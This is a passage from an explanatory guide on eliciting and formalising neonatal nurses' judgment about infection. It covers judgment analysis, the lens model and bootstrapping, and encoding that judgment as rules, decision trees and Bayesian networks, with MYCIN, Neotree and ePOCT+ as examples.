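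Review by other experts is a stronger check. Militello's thesis reports that a separate group of nurses judged the findings of the newborn infection interviews to be accurate, useful and specific. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026), on sepsis training for nursing students, paired interviews about recognising sepsis with a separate study that sought agreement among sepsis leaders on what and how to teach. Tool builders, including the makers of ePOCT+, a tool for treating sick children, use panels in a similar way. But experts can share an error, so their agreement can't replace finding out which babies were infected.

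Observation shows whether people do what they say. Of the 80 studies in the review by Swaby and colleagues, 27 included observation. An observer on the newborn unit might see the nurse touch every baby's feet before looking at the monitor, a habit so familiar that it never came up in the interview. The observer would then ask what the nurse learned from the touch, because watching alone cannot show that.

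The most demanding check is to test the account on new cases. The team writes down the cues and the rule it thinks the nurse follows, predicts what the nurse will do with babies not discussed in any interview, and compares the predictions with what the nurse does. Each wrong prediction suggests a missing cue or a wrong idea about how the cues combine. The team can also look for these errors by fitting a statistical model to the nurse's past decisions.

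New cases can also show whether the cues point to infection, provided that staff record them before the result is known. Coggins, Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Sepsis Huddles in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, used records from a unit where staff held a short team discussion, or huddle, when they evaluated a baby for infection. The researchers aimed to compare the signs that staff documented as prompting each evaluation with whether the baby had a late-onset infection. A hospital that collected its nurses' reasons this way would avoid much of the hindsight that affects retold cases, but it would learn only about babies whom somebody had decided to evaluate. To find out how often pale skin and a fast pulse occur without infection, the nurses would also have to record what they saw in babies they chose not to evaluate, and somebody would have to follow those babies up.

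## Inferring a clinician's rules from past decisions

Judgment analysis, also called policy capturing, works even when clinicians can't explain their judgments, because it only requires them to make those judgments repeatedly. Researchers give a clinician a large set of cases in which the cues vary, record the decision on each, and use regression to estimate how much each cue influenced the decisions.

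For the newborn nurse, each case might describe a baby's colour, pulse, temperature and activity, and the nurse would rate how likely an infection is. Regression finds the weights that bring this equation as close as possible to the nurse's ratings:

predicted rating = constant + w₁ × pallor + w₂ × pulse + w₃ × temperature + w₄ × activity

Researchers call the set of weights the nurse's policy. A large weight on pallor means the nurse's rating rises a lot when a baby is pale and the other cues stay the same. If the nurse answers only yes or no, researchers use logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes. The equation can predict the nurse's answers very well without describing how the nurse reached them.

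In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, Dwyer, MacNeela and colleagues (2018) sent 28 Irish general practitioners 34 versions of one fictional patient, a 45-year-old factory worker with back pain. The versions differed only in his mobility, self-esteem, sleep, motivation and current pain. The doctors rated how severe each case was now and how likely it was to lead to disability. For a typical doctor, a weighted combination of these five cues accounted for about 80% of the variation in the severity ratings and 74% of the variation in the disability ratings.

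Each doctor was fairly predictable, but their policies differed widely. In judging severity, one doctor put 90% of the weight on mobility and another put 98% on current pain. Averaging the two would produce a policy that neither follows. The weights also depended on the question asked. No doctor gave motivation the most weight when judging current severity, but 39% did when judging future disability. Asking a nurse "how ill is this baby?" may therefore yield different weights than asking "does this baby need a test?"

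### Building the cases

A common rule of thumb is at least five cases for every cue, and some researchers recommend up to ten. The newborn nurse's four cues would therefore need 20 to 40 cases. In *Vignette studies of medical choice and judgement*, Bachmann, Mühleisen and colleagues (2008) reviewed 30 such studies of clinicians, which used from three to 130 cases. They advise against more than six to eight cues per case, because people struggle to combine that much information. The evidence they cite suggests that adding cases makes answers less reliable but does not shift them in one direction.

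The designer also has to decide how to combine the cues in each case. Varying each cue independently makes it easy to separate their effects, but it produces combinations of signs that no nurse has ever seen in a baby. Sampling real patients avoids this, but several of their signs tend to worsen at once, and regression then can't identify which one the clinician was responding to.

In *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements*, Yang, Thompson and colleagues (2013) asked 97 nurses and nursing students which patients in 20 real emergency admissions were at risk of suddenly getting worse. They repeated five of the cases to check consistency. The five cues were so closely related that the researchers had to drop one, the patient's level of consciousness, to get usable weights.

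The same nurses then judged the same patients as played by a computerised manikin, with breathing sounds and a bedside monitor. Their judgments correlated 0.55 with the real patients' outcomes when the nurses worked on paper, and 0.50 when they used the manikin. They were about equally consistent in both settings, but their use of the cues matched the true pattern of risk less well with the manikin. Even the manikin couldn't show pale skin, which matters a great deal for the newborn tool.

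Yang and colleagues describe earlier studies with conflicting results on whether clinicians' responses to written cases match what they do at work. Nine rheumatologists gave similar ratings to real patients and, some weeks later, to written versions of them. But general practitioners' answers to written cases did not correlate with how often they referred patients, and in another study doctors ordered fewer tests in practice than they did for written cases. The hospital would be wise to check the nurse's fitted weights against some of the nurse's decisions on the unit.

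### Stated weights and fitted weights

Researchers can also ask clinicians how much weight they give each cue and compare the answers with the regression weights. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed such comparisons in 1971 and concluded that people rely more on a few major cues, and less on minor ones, than they think. John Kirwan and colleagues reported in 1986 that rheumatologists could not accurately describe their own policies for assessing rheumatoid arthritis.

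A neonatal nurse might sincerely list eight signs in an interview when two of them account for nearly all the nurse's decisions. A tool that gave all eight equal weight would imitate those decisions poorly. But when the interview and a regression on past decisions disagree, the regression isn't always right. If pale babies in the cases nearly always had a fast pulse, the regression's split of weight between those two signs is close to arbitrary. A sign that matters only in rare emergencies will also get a small weight if the cases include few emergencies.

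The hospital could show the nurse the fitted weights and ask whether they look right. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty found in later experiments that many people who described their policies poorly could still pick out their own from a set that included other people's.

### The lens model

The weights show how the nurse judges, but not whether the nurse is right. To study both together, researchers use the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. It pictures the cues as a lens standing between the truth, which the clinician cannot see directly, and the clinician's judgment. Researchers fit one regression that predicts the truth from the cues and another that predicts the judgment from the same cues. The lens equation links the two:

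r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Every term except the square roots is a correlation.

- r is the clinician's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the truth.
- Re is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth. It is low when the cues are poor guides, however skilled the clinician.
- Rs is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the clinician's judgments. Researchers usually treat it as a measure of consistency.
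- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is high when the clinician weights the cues much as the truth requires.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions fail to explain. It is above 0 when the clinician uses something valid that the weighted sum misses, such as an unlisted cue or a telling combination.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the newborn nurse has a G of 0.8, an Re of 0.7, an Rs of 0.8 and a C of 0. The nurse's accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.45. If predictions from the equation fitted to the nurse's judgments replace those judgments, Rs becomes 1 because the equation applies the same weights every time, and accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56.

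The equation predicts infection more accurately than the nurse, even though it was built without data on which babies had infections. A tired nurse may rate a baby differently at the end of a shift than at the start, for reasons unrelated to infection. The equation keeps the nurse's general approach but removes this random variation. Psychologists call this bootstrapping, a term that has a different meaning in statistics.

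Bootstrapping makes predictions worse if the nurse uses enough useful information that the equation leaves out. With these numbers, the second term of the lens equation is about 0.43 × C, and the fitted equation omits it entirely. The nurse does better than the equation once C is above about 0.26. If C were 0.4, the nurse would score about 0.62 and the equation 0.56. This could happen if the nurse notices that a baby doesn't fuss during a nappy change and nobody put fussing on the list of cues.

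Bootstrapping also does not raise a low G. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* compared the weights nurses used on paper cases with weights fitted to patient outcomes. The nurses gave too little weight to consciousness, breathing rate and blood pressure, and too much to heart rate and temperature. An equation fitted to their judgments would repeat these errors more consistently than the nurses do.

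### Models that outperform the clinicians they copy

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested whether equations fitted to real clinicians' judgments were more accurate than the clinicians themselves. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patient's scores on a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted an equation to each psychologist's ratings, using the questionnaire's 11 scales as cues. The reference standard was the patient's actual diagnosis.

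On average, the psychologists' ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and their equations' ratings correlated 0.31. The gain was small, but 86% of the equations beat the psychologist they came from. To rule out an advantage from testing the equations on the same cases used to fit them, Goldberg also fitted them to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, where they still beat the psychologists 72% of the time.

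Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings worked better than modeling one psychologist. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and an equation fitted to it did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so fitting an equation could add little. A hospital can't ask 29 nurses about every baby, but it could ask several nurses to judge one set of cases and fit an equation to their average judgments.

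Goldberg's psychologists judged from a questionnaire alone, and the advantage of bootstrapping is less clear for experts in general. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 78 papers covering 259 sets of judgments (249 in the version published in 2008), in fields from medicine to weather forecasting. People's accuracy averaged 0.55, and their equations would have averaged 0.64. But the gain was 0.11 for novices and only 0.01 for experts. Experts had an average C of 0.17, against 0.03 for novices, which suggests they used valid information the equations lacked. Only 27 of the sets involved experts, and most of the studies took place in laboratories.

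Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies that gave people feedback on their accuracy, because clinicians rarely get it. They found an average gain of 0.07 across 52 tasks and no gain in medicine. When they corrected a smaller set of studies for measurement error and similar problems, the gain in medicine rose to 0.35. The corrected figure estimates the gain with ideal measurements, which hospitals don't have, so the uncorrected result is probably a better guide to what a hospital would gain.

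A fitted equation may still be useful where nobody has outcome data. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (*Improving out-of-population prediction*, 2025) asked 1,440 people in the United States to estimate monthly temperatures in cities around the world. Models fitted to these estimates were more accurate than the estimates themselves, and helped most with cities in the southern hemisphere, which participants knew least about. This fits the pattern of larger gains for novices, but it doesn't show that an experienced nurse would benefit as much.

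### Clinical versus statistical prediction

If the hospital knows which babies turned out to have infections, it can fit the equation to those outcomes instead of to the nurse's judgments. The psychologist Paul Meehl made the case for such formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed 20 studies comparing clinicians with statistical formulas and found that the formulas did as well or better in essentially all of them. Kaufmann and Wittmann report that a later review of 136 medical and psychological studies, by Grove and colleagues, reached much the same conclusion, although clinicians matched or beat the formula in some.

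Goldberg's data show how much outcomes can add. A simple formula that added and subtracted five of the questionnaire's scales correlated 0.44 with the diagnoses, while the best of the 29 psychologists reached 0.39. Goldberg concluded that when outcomes are available, clinicians should focus on finding new cues and better ways to combine them.

Defenders of expertise reply that a skilled clinician sees patterns that a weighted sum cannot represent. A fast pulse, for example, might mean one thing in a pale baby and another in a baby who has just been crying. The objection is plausible, and Meehl had expected patterns to matter in the questionnaire task, but Goldberg's psychologists had an average C of only 0.08, too little to make up for their inconsistency. Goldberg also describes an experiment in which the right answer depended on a complicated combination of cues. One person learned the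 task to an accuracy of 0.84, and a weighted sum fitted to that person's answers reached 0.89. Weighted sums can approximate many patterns well enough that the person's inconsistency reduces accuracy more than leaving out the pattern does.

Another objection is that formulas leave out rare facts that should change the prediction. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. A nurse who knows that a baby is pale because of recent blood loss likewise has reason to overrule a formula. But letting clinicians overrule the formula helps only if they can tell real exceptions from cases that merely feel exceptional.

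The most important objection for tool builders is that these comparisons often give clinicians a list of cues, when much of the skill lies in noticing them. The evidence partly supports this. Karelaia and Hogarth found that replacing people with their equations gained 0.10 when researchers supplied the cues, but only 0.05 when people had to find or assess the cues themselves.

But an expert who notices the right cues may still weight them badly, so it helps to take the weights from patient data. In 1972 Hillel Einhorn studied three pathologists who examined 193 biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They rated nine features of each slide and then the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings predicted poorly how long patients survived, and equations built to reproduce those ratings did no better. But the pathologists' ratings of the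 separate features did help predict survival when Einhorn used a formula whose weights were fitted to the survival data.

### When the decisions come from hospital records

A hospital's records may already hold thousands of decisions about real babies, far more than the 40 invented cases a nurse can judge in an afternoon. In *Patient Factors Influencing the Prescribing of Lipid Lowering Drugs for Primary Prevention*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2013) used records from 421 British general practices to follow patients without heart disease for two years. They used logistic regression to identify what influenced whether a doctor prescribed a cholesterol-lowering drug. Because these were real decisions, the doctors couldn't have been behaving differently for a researcher.

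A recorded decision can reflect more than a doctor's clinical judgment. In *Reasons of general practitioners for not prescribing lipid-lowering medication* (2009), Ab, Denig and colleagues asked seven Dutch doctors why particular patients with diabetes were not on these drugs, although a guideline recommended them for most such patients. Some of the reasons had to do with the patient and others with the doctor. In a database, all of these cases would appear only as a missing prescription.

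Suppose the laboratory handles few samples at night, so doctors on the newborn unit put off borderline tests until morning. A regression on the records would rate the same pale baby as less likely to need a test at 3 a.m. than at 9 a.m. If a protocol requires a test for every baby above a certain temperature, the regression will give temperature a large weight even if the nurse pays little attention to it. The records may also include the doctor's order for a test but not the nurse's call that led to it.

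Missing data cause subtler problems. If staff take a baby's pulse more often when they are already worried, the mere existence of a reading will predict a test. If nobody records that a baby has stopped fussing, the regression can't give that cue a weight. If babies who have stopped fussing also tend to be pale, the regression will give pallor too much weight, and the tool will overestimate the need to test pale babies who are fussing normally.

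Bootstrapping cannot remove these distortions, because it only averages out random variation. If every doctor on the unit delays tests at night, the delay is part of the pattern, so the equation will reproduce it.

The hospital can include the hour, the staffing level and any protocol in the regression, so that less of their effect ends up in the weights for the baby's signs. It can also give the nurse invented cases and compare the weights inferred from those answers with the weights inferred from the records. If temperature matters a great deal in the records but hardly at all in the nurse's answers, the team should find out whether a protocol, a habit or the artificial cases explain the difference before using either weight in the tool.

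## Writing the reasoning as rules, decision trees and networks

Interviews and regression give the hospital an account of the nurse's judgment that might fit in one sentence: "If she's gone pale and her pulse is up, and she isn't just cold, ring the doctor." A colleague could act on that, but to put it into a tool, the team has to define each term, find the exceptions the nurse didn't mention, choose the order of the checks, and decide what happens when nobody has taken the baby's temperature.

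### Making the sentence exact

MYCIN was a 1970s system that advised on serious infections. The doctors who supplied its knowledge were not used to analyzing their own reasoning. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, a chapter by the system's developers, it was "totally useless" to ask them for everything they knew, so the developers discussed difficult cases with them and picked out one fact at a time. Another chapter, *Knowledge Engineering*, shows how a user entered such a fact. The user typed that an organism was a "gram negative rod". The program split the phrase into two conditions, one for how the organism reacts to a laboratory stain and one for its shape, and printed the whole rule for the user to approve or correct.

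"Gone pale" needs the same treatment. Two nurses could disagree about it because they looked at different parts of the baby, or because one was comparing with yesterday and the other with an hour ago. The hospital might settle on these definitions, which are invented and not clinical advice:

| The nurse's words | Definition in the tool |
| --- | --- |
| "gone pale" | Lips and gums less pink than at the last recorded check, under the same light |
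| "her pulse is up" | Above the unit's limit for the baby's age on two readings, with the baby not crying |
| "just cold" | Temperature below 36.5°C, and somebody uncovered the baby within the past hour |

Two nurses can then assess the same babies separately, and the team can calculate kappa to measure how well their records agree. If the nurses still disagree about pallor, the definition needs more work or the tool needs a different cue.

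*Development and Implementation of Digital Diagnostic Algorithms for Neonatal Units* (Gannon, Larsson and colleagues, 2024) describes Neotree, a tablet system for newborn units in Zimbabwe and Malawi. In 11 workshops, newborn specialists wrote down how and when staff measure each problem, what categories it falls into, how to code it, and what to do about it. For temperature they used the World Health Organization (WHO) categories, in which 36 to 36.4°C is mild hypothermia and 32 to 35.9°C is moderate. The code they proposed defined mild as above 35.9°C and below 36.5°C, and moderate as above 31.9°C and below 36°C, so a reading of 35.95°C counts as both. This overlap is harmless with a thermometer that shows one decimal place, but it could cause harm if somebody later connects a more precise probe.

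Temperature was one of the easy cases, but sepsis took several meetings to define, and the specialists referred it to an international working group for further research. Gannon and colleagues classed it as a complex algorithm with weak evidence, so the invented hospital has chosen one of the hardest problems on the unit.

Experts tend to leave out exceptions, presumably because a colleague would supply them. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey studied MYCIN's rules while trying to use them to teach medical students. One rule linked a rash of tiny bleeding spots to a bacterium that causes meningitis, unless the patient had leukaemia, which can cause the same rash. An interviewer can bring out such exceptions by asking "what if" questions about every cue.

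The exceptions need checking as well. A low temperature can itself be a sign of infection in a newborn, so a tool that ignored pallor in every cold baby would miss some infected babies. The definition of "just cold" above therefore also requires a reason for the baby to be cold.

The nurse's sentence gives no order for the checks, though the order can change the findings. Taking a temperature may make a baby cry, and crying raises the pulse, so the tool should prompt for the pulse first. Doctors using MYCIN complained that its questions jumped around. They expected to give the site, timing and method of a laboratory sample as soon as it came up, so the developers added a fixed set of opening questions for each sample, accepting that some answers would turn out to be unnecessary.

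Finally, the team has to distinguish "no" from "not checked". If the night nurse hasn't taken a temperature, the tool can't establish whether the baby is just cold. It could stay silent, assume the baby is warm enough, or prompt the nurse to measure. Silence is the most dangerous option because the nurse could mistake it for an all-clear. Assuming the baby is warm would lead to some unnecessary calls to the doctor, while responding to a prompt takes the nurse about a minute. The best choice is probably to prompt, and to advise calling the doctor if no reading follows.

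### If-then rules

As rules, the nurse's sentence might look like this:

```
RULE 1
IF    the baby has gone pale
AND   the baby's pulse is fast
AND   the baby is not just cold
THEN  suspect infection

RULE 2
IF    the temperature is below 36.5°C
AND   somebody uncovered the baby within the past hour
THEN  the baby is just cold

RULE 3
IF    staff should suspect infection
THEN  advise calling the doctor about an infection test
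```

MYCIN's rules had the same form, plus a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. In *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, van Melle gives a rule for identifying bacteria. If the organism is gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*. The system grew to about 500 rules.

MYCIN applied rules by backward chaining, which means working back from a conclusion to the facts it depends on. In the newborn example, the goal is to decide whether to call the doctor. Rule 3 could settle this, but it depends on whether staff should suspect infection, so that becomes a new goal. Rule 1 could settle the new goal, and its first condition is pallor. No rule can establish pallor, so the program prompts the nurse for it. If the baby is not pale, Rule 1 fails, and the nurse never has to enter a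 pulse or temperature. If the baby is pale with a fast pulse, the program moves on to Rule 2 to find out whether the baby is just cold.

Backward chaining keeps the questions relevant, and it suited MYCIN because a doctor who wanted advice could mostly reply in single words. But somebody has to start the consultation, and a night nurse who hasn't noticed that anything is wrong won't open the tool, even though that nurse needs it most. Forward chaining starts from the data instead and applies every rule whose conditions hold, so a fast pulse on the monitor could trigger a prompt to look at the baby's colour. MYCIN had a few forward-chaining rules, mainly to avoid asking questions that earlier answers had settled.

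When a MYCIN user couldn't supply a fact, the program skipped the rule that needed it. For Rule 1, this would produce the dangerous silence described above. MYCIN's developers could override this behavior with a default rule that assigned a value if one was still missing after the program had tried everything else. Because the default was a rule, it appeared in the program's explanations like any other step.

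Those explanations are the main strength of rules. A doctor could type WHY in reply to a question, and MYCIN displayed the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again showed the goal behind that rule, and so on up the chain. Rules are also easy to add. If the nurse remembers that a pale baby who doesn't fuss also needs a call, the team can write a fourth rule without changing the others.

However, adding rules without checking the existing ones can cause errors. The developers had assumed that experts could safely write rules this way, and *Knowledge Engineering* concedes that this was partly wrong. The "gram negative rod" in the earlier example came from a rule that also concluded *Bacteroides*, but with a certainty of 0.9. It had the three conditions of the 0.6 rule and two more, that the organism came from the blood and that it had entered through the gut. If both rules were in one knowledge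 base, any organism that satisfied the longer rule would also satisfy the shorter one, and the program would count the same evidence twice. Later software from the same group warned experts about such overlaps.

Rules also leave out the reasons behind them. Clancey's example is a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently stains the teeth, but the rule doesn't include this. A doctor who knows the reason might accept stained teeth to save a child's life, while a program with only the rule has no basis for an exception. Clancey found that doctors often couldn't justify rules they believed and followed, so a team should ask for the reason while the expert is still thinking about the case. MYCIN's developers eventually added fields to each rule for its author, supporting references and a written justification.

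Some expertise didn't fit into rules. Choosing drugs in MYCIN meant weighing whole combinations against each other, so its developers eventually wrote that part as an ordinary algorithm, with rules to evaluate the options it proposed.

### Decision trees

A decision tree fixes the order of the questions and gives every possible set of answers an ending. Here is the same fragment, again with invented details:

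```
Has the baby gone pale?
├─ No:  continue normal checks
└─ Yes: Is the pulse fast?
        ├─ No:  check again in 30 minutes
        └─ Yes: Is the temperature below 36.5°C?
                ├─ Not measured: measure it now; if you can't, call the doctor
                ├─ No:  call the doctor about an infection test
                └─ Yes: Did somebody uncover the baby in the past hour?
                        ├─ No or not known: call the doctor about an infection test
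                        └─ Yes: warm the baby and check again in 30 minutes
```

Each path through the tree is equivalent to one rule, but drawing the tree forced the team to make decisions that the rules left open. The nurse never mentioned what to do about a pale baby with a normal pulse, so the three rules give no advice for that baby, and a reader might not notice the gap. In the tree, that branch needs an ending, so somebody has to go back and ask. Trees also suit inexperienced staff, who can follow one on paper and see how they reached the advice.

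The drawback is that an early answer can rule out everything after it. A baby with a fast pulse who has stopped fussing leaves this tree at the first question if the baby isn't noticeably pale, or if the nurse misses the pallor. A rule set could still catch the baby through another rule, but the tree would have to repeat the pulse and fussing questions under "No". Such repetition makes trees grow quickly. Ten yes-or-no questions can produce up to 1,024 endings, too many for a doctor to review, so designers have to decide which combinations to leave out.

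Decision trees also don't show how close a case came to taking a different branch. Temperatures of 36.4°C and 34°C lead down the same branch, and a nurse who hesitated over the baby's colour gets the same advice as one who was sure.

### Networks

A Bayesian network represents what tends to cause what. Each node is something that may or may not be true of the baby, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects how likely the second is. For the newborn fragment, the team might draw these arrows:

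```
Infection ──→ Pale skin, Fast pulse, Low temperature
Chilling  ──→ Pale skin, Low temperature
```

The missing arrows matter as much as the ones drawn. The network has no arrow from chilling to fast pulse, which implies that chilling doesn't change a baby's pulse. If that is wrong, its estimates for chilled babies will be wrong. Arrows cannot form a loop.

Each node also needs probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. The probability of any complete description of a baby is then a product of these smaller pieces:

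P(infection, chilling, pale, fast, low) = P(infection) × P(chilling) × P(pale given infection, chilling) × P(fast given infection) × P(low given infection, chilling)

A table of every combination of five yes-or-no nodes would need 31 separate numbers. The network needs 12: one each for infection and chilling, two for fast pulse, and four each for pale skin and low temperature. It needs fewer only because some pairs of nodes have no arrow between them, and this advantage disappears if the team draws too many arrows. A sign with six possible causes needs 64 numbers, more than any nurse could sensibly estimate.

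Networks handle the nurse's "just cold" much better than the other two forms. Pallor raises the probability of both infection and chilling. If the night nurse reports that the baby was uncovered for a long procedure, chilling becomes more likely, and the probability of infection falls because the pallor now has another explanation. It doesn't fall to zero, since a baby can be both chilled and infected. Rule 1 and the tree have to treat "just cold" as either true or false. When two signs share a cause and that cause is a node, the network also avoids the double counting that comes from multiplying their likelihood ratios.

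Missing data also cause less trouble in a network. If no temperature was recorded, the calculation covers both fever and no fever, weighting each by how likely it is. This works only if the absence of a reading carries no information, but on a unit where nurses measure more often when they are worried, a missing reading suggests that the nurse was not worried.

The network gives a probability of infection but loses the procedure, including the order of questions and the advice. The hospital still has to decide how high the probability must be before anyone wakes a doctor. The network also can't represent change over time unless the team adds separate nodes for the baby's colour now and an hour ago. A nurse can't easily trace how 12 numbers produced the result, so it is harder to object to than Rule 1.

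A team can combine the forms. The newborn tool could use a network to estimate the probability of infection and a short tree to guide the night nurse through the checks. Where staff have little training and there is no reliable data on probabilities, a tree alone may be the practical choice.

### How a team built ePOCT+

Tan, Cobuccio and colleagues (2023) chose a tree for this kind of setting in *ePOCT+ and the medAL-suite*. ePOCT+ guides primary care staff, mostly nurses and other non-physicians, through a consultation with a sick child and ends with a suggested diagnosis and treatment. The team developed it first for Tanzania, then adapted it for Rwanda, Senegal, Kenya and India.

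Most of its content came from documents. It was based mainly on an earlier version, which the team had tested in a randomised trial, and on WHO's chart booklet for childhood illness. Staff had complained that previous tools didn't cover many of the illnesses they saw, so the team added conditions such as injuries, urinary infections and abdominal pain, mainly from national guidelines. Where a guideline was too vague to turn into yes-or-no logic, the team briefly searched the research literature. A brief search can miss studies, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that systematic reviews would have been better.

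They used four criteria to decide which signs to include. The first was whether staff in a primary care clinic could assess a sign reliably and would be willing to do so. The second was how well the sign identified a disease or predicted that a child would get worse. The third was whether its sensitivity and specificity suited the decision at hand. The fourth was to leave room for the clinician's overall impression of the child.

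For the first criterion, the team drew on earlier research, interviews and observation, and ran a Delphi survey of 30 Tanzanian health workers. In a Delphi survey, participants usually answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. The team left out pain scores, cool hands and feet, and a weak and fast pulse because it judged that primary care staff couldn't feasibly or reliably assess them. It also left out capillary refill time, which is how long colour takes to return to the skin after someone presses on it.

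The team dropped capillary refill even though a review of earlier studies had found that it predicts severe illness well. When criteria conflicted like this, the team often took advice from local experts. Tan and colleagues suggest that training might make it possible to add some of the omitted signs later. Their list doesn't transfer directly to the invented newborn unit, where monitors measure the pulse continuously, but the hospital could apply the same criterion to its night staff.

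The third criterion determined the order of the tree's branches. The first branches look for severely ill children, where missing a case could be fatal, so they need high sensitivity. Few of the remaining children over two months old need antibiotics, so the later branches need high specificity. Several of these later branches use a blood test for C-reactive protein, which rises with inflammation, and the threshold for giving antibiotics is lower for children with other illnesses. Tan and colleagues admit that most of the available signs were not sensitive and specific enough for either set of branches.

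The fourth criterion is unusual, because many designers try to keep unexplained judgment out of a tree. ePOCT+ includes questions such as whether the child appears well or unwell, and whether breathing is so difficult that the child needs referral. These combine many small observations into one answer, which shortens the consultation and keeps some of the tacit knowledge that a list of signs would lose. But to answer the breathing question, the clinician has to make the decision that the tool should support. The screen also shows which answers lead to referral, so a nurse who doesn't want to refer a child can choose a different one. Tan and colleagues note that nobody knows how accurate these impressions are among primary care staff in poorer countries.

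Thirteen clinicians from six medical institutions then reviewed the tree. Five worked in Tanzania, and the other eight had experience in low- or middle-income countries. The health ministry or an independent expert group also reviewed each country's version. In Tanzania and Rwanda, panel members gave their opinions on the more novel branches one at a time, which makes it harder for one senior doctor to dominate. They then discussed the opinions and took a majority vote.

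Team members also ran more than 500 cases through the software at their desks, partly to check that it produced the output the clinicians had specified. Feasibility tests with over 200 patients in 20 health facilities then exposed problems that no reviewer had caught. During one consultation, a child with convulsions was brought into the room. The clinician put down the tablet, treated the child from memory, and gave the wrong type and dose of antibiotic. In response, the team added an emergency button that works from any point in the tree. The team also added alternatives for recommended medicines that were out of stock. Clinicians sometimes entered signs that led to a severe diagnosis they disagreed with, so the screen now highlights those signs.

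Missing data caused the hardest problem. Staff often didn't count a child's breaths, especially when the clinic was busy, and the tree couldn't continue without a number. Making the count compulsory would have encouraged staff to invent one. The team decided to let them estimate the rate after a warning that this was less reliable, reasoning that staff would at least look at the child's breathing. A "not measured" option would have been more honest, but someone would have had to decide which diagnosis should follow.

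The team then piloted the improved version in more than 2,000 consultations, after two days of training and with on-site support. The feasibility tests and pilot could show whether staff were able to use the tree, but not whether children did better, which Tan and colleagues left to later studies.

### From guideline to software

ePOCT+ is one of several tools built from WHO's booklet, and they did not come out the same. Beynon, Guérin and colleagues (2023), in *Digitalizing Clinical Guidelines*, compared four of them. Two covered babies under two months old and two did not yet. One followed the booklet's order, finishing each symptom before starting the next, while ePOCT+ grouped all the questions, then all the examinations, as clinicians normally do. Some differences reflected local diseases and resources, but others came from interpretation. For fever without malaria or measles, the booklet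 tells staff to "look for any bacterial cause" and lists some signs in footnotes, without clear criteria. Most of the teams wrote their own. The comparison came from people involved in building the tools, and they did not test which version gave the best advice.

WHO's response is a framework called SMART Guidelines, which divides the path from text to software into five layers. The last column applies it to the invented newborn tool:

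| Layer | What it contains | The newborn example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Narrative | Guideline text | "Consider infection in a baby who becomes pale" |
| 2. Operational | Workflows, decision logic and data requirements that people can read | A table row: pale, fast pulse, not just cold, call the doctor |
| 3. Machine readable | Structured logic and data definitions, independent of any one product | Temperature in °C, below 36.5, with the time of the reading |
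| 4. Executable | Working software | The prompt on the night nurse's screen |
| 5. Dynamic | Algorithms that developers train and improve on local data | A pulse limit adjusted to the unit's own records |

WHO's *SMART Guidelines* page calls putting recommendations into digital systems "prone to error", and each step can introduce different errors. Moving from the first layer to the second means replacing vague language with definite conditions. Levine (2024), in *Digitization and adaptation of the World Health Organization (WHO) integrated management*, reports that converting the guideline for sick young infants exposed inconsistencies, gaps and questions of interpretation, which national expert panels then settled. *Adapting a digital quality improvement system (Neotree) for newborn care* relied on paediatricians' advice because Malawi had no national guideline to convert for sick babies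 in its smaller facilities.

WHO publishes ready-made second layers, called digital adaptation kits (DAKs), for subjects including antenatal care, HIV and, since July 2025, postnatal care. *Authoring a DAK*, WHO's instructions for writing them, calls for content that the guidelines state explicitly and for generic parts that suit 80% of contexts. This stops the writers from adding their own opinions, but it also stops a kit from resolving what the guideline left open, so each country may still resolve it differently. A language model could draft the missing logic quickly, but somebody would still have to decide whether to accept it.

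Errors between the second and third layers are smaller and harder to see. For example, Neotree's overlapping temperature bands look fine to a doctor reading them in a table. In the fourth layer, the programmer may make a mistake or have to decide something the table doesn't cover, such as whether a nurse can go back and change an answer. Beynon and colleagues found that using the finished product often revealed problems that were invisible in the written version. The fifth layer depends on what staff have recorded. If nurses estimate breathing rates on busy days, an algorithm retrained on those records will treat the estimates as measurements.

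Tan and colleagues add that errors are more likely when different people write each layer and keep changing it. If a programmer fixes a threshold in the software but nobody updates the readable version, the experts will keep approving a tree that is no longer the one used to treat patients. To avoid this, the ePOCT+ team merged the second and third layers. Clinicians build the tree by dragging boxes on a screen, and the software runs what they have drawn. This removes one handover, but it also removes a programmer who might have asked what a vague term like "pale" meant.

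## Putting probabilities and thresholds on expert judgment

The network for the newborn tool needs 12 probabilities before it can produce an answer. Rules and trees also depend on probabilities but leave them unstated. Under Rule 1, staff suspect infection in a pale baby with a fast pulse, but the chance of infection could be one in two or one in twenty. The hospital needs to know which to decide sensibly whether to wake a doctor. A tool also needs numbers to weigh conflicting signs, such as pale skin in a baby who is otherwise lively.

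Experts are often better at noticing cues than at weighting them, so the expert who supplied the cues may not be the best person to supply the numbers.

### Why experts' numbers are often wrong

Pale babies who became very ill are more memorable than pale babies who turned out to be fine. The neonatal nurse is therefore likely to overestimate how often infected babies look pale and underestimate how often healthy babies do.

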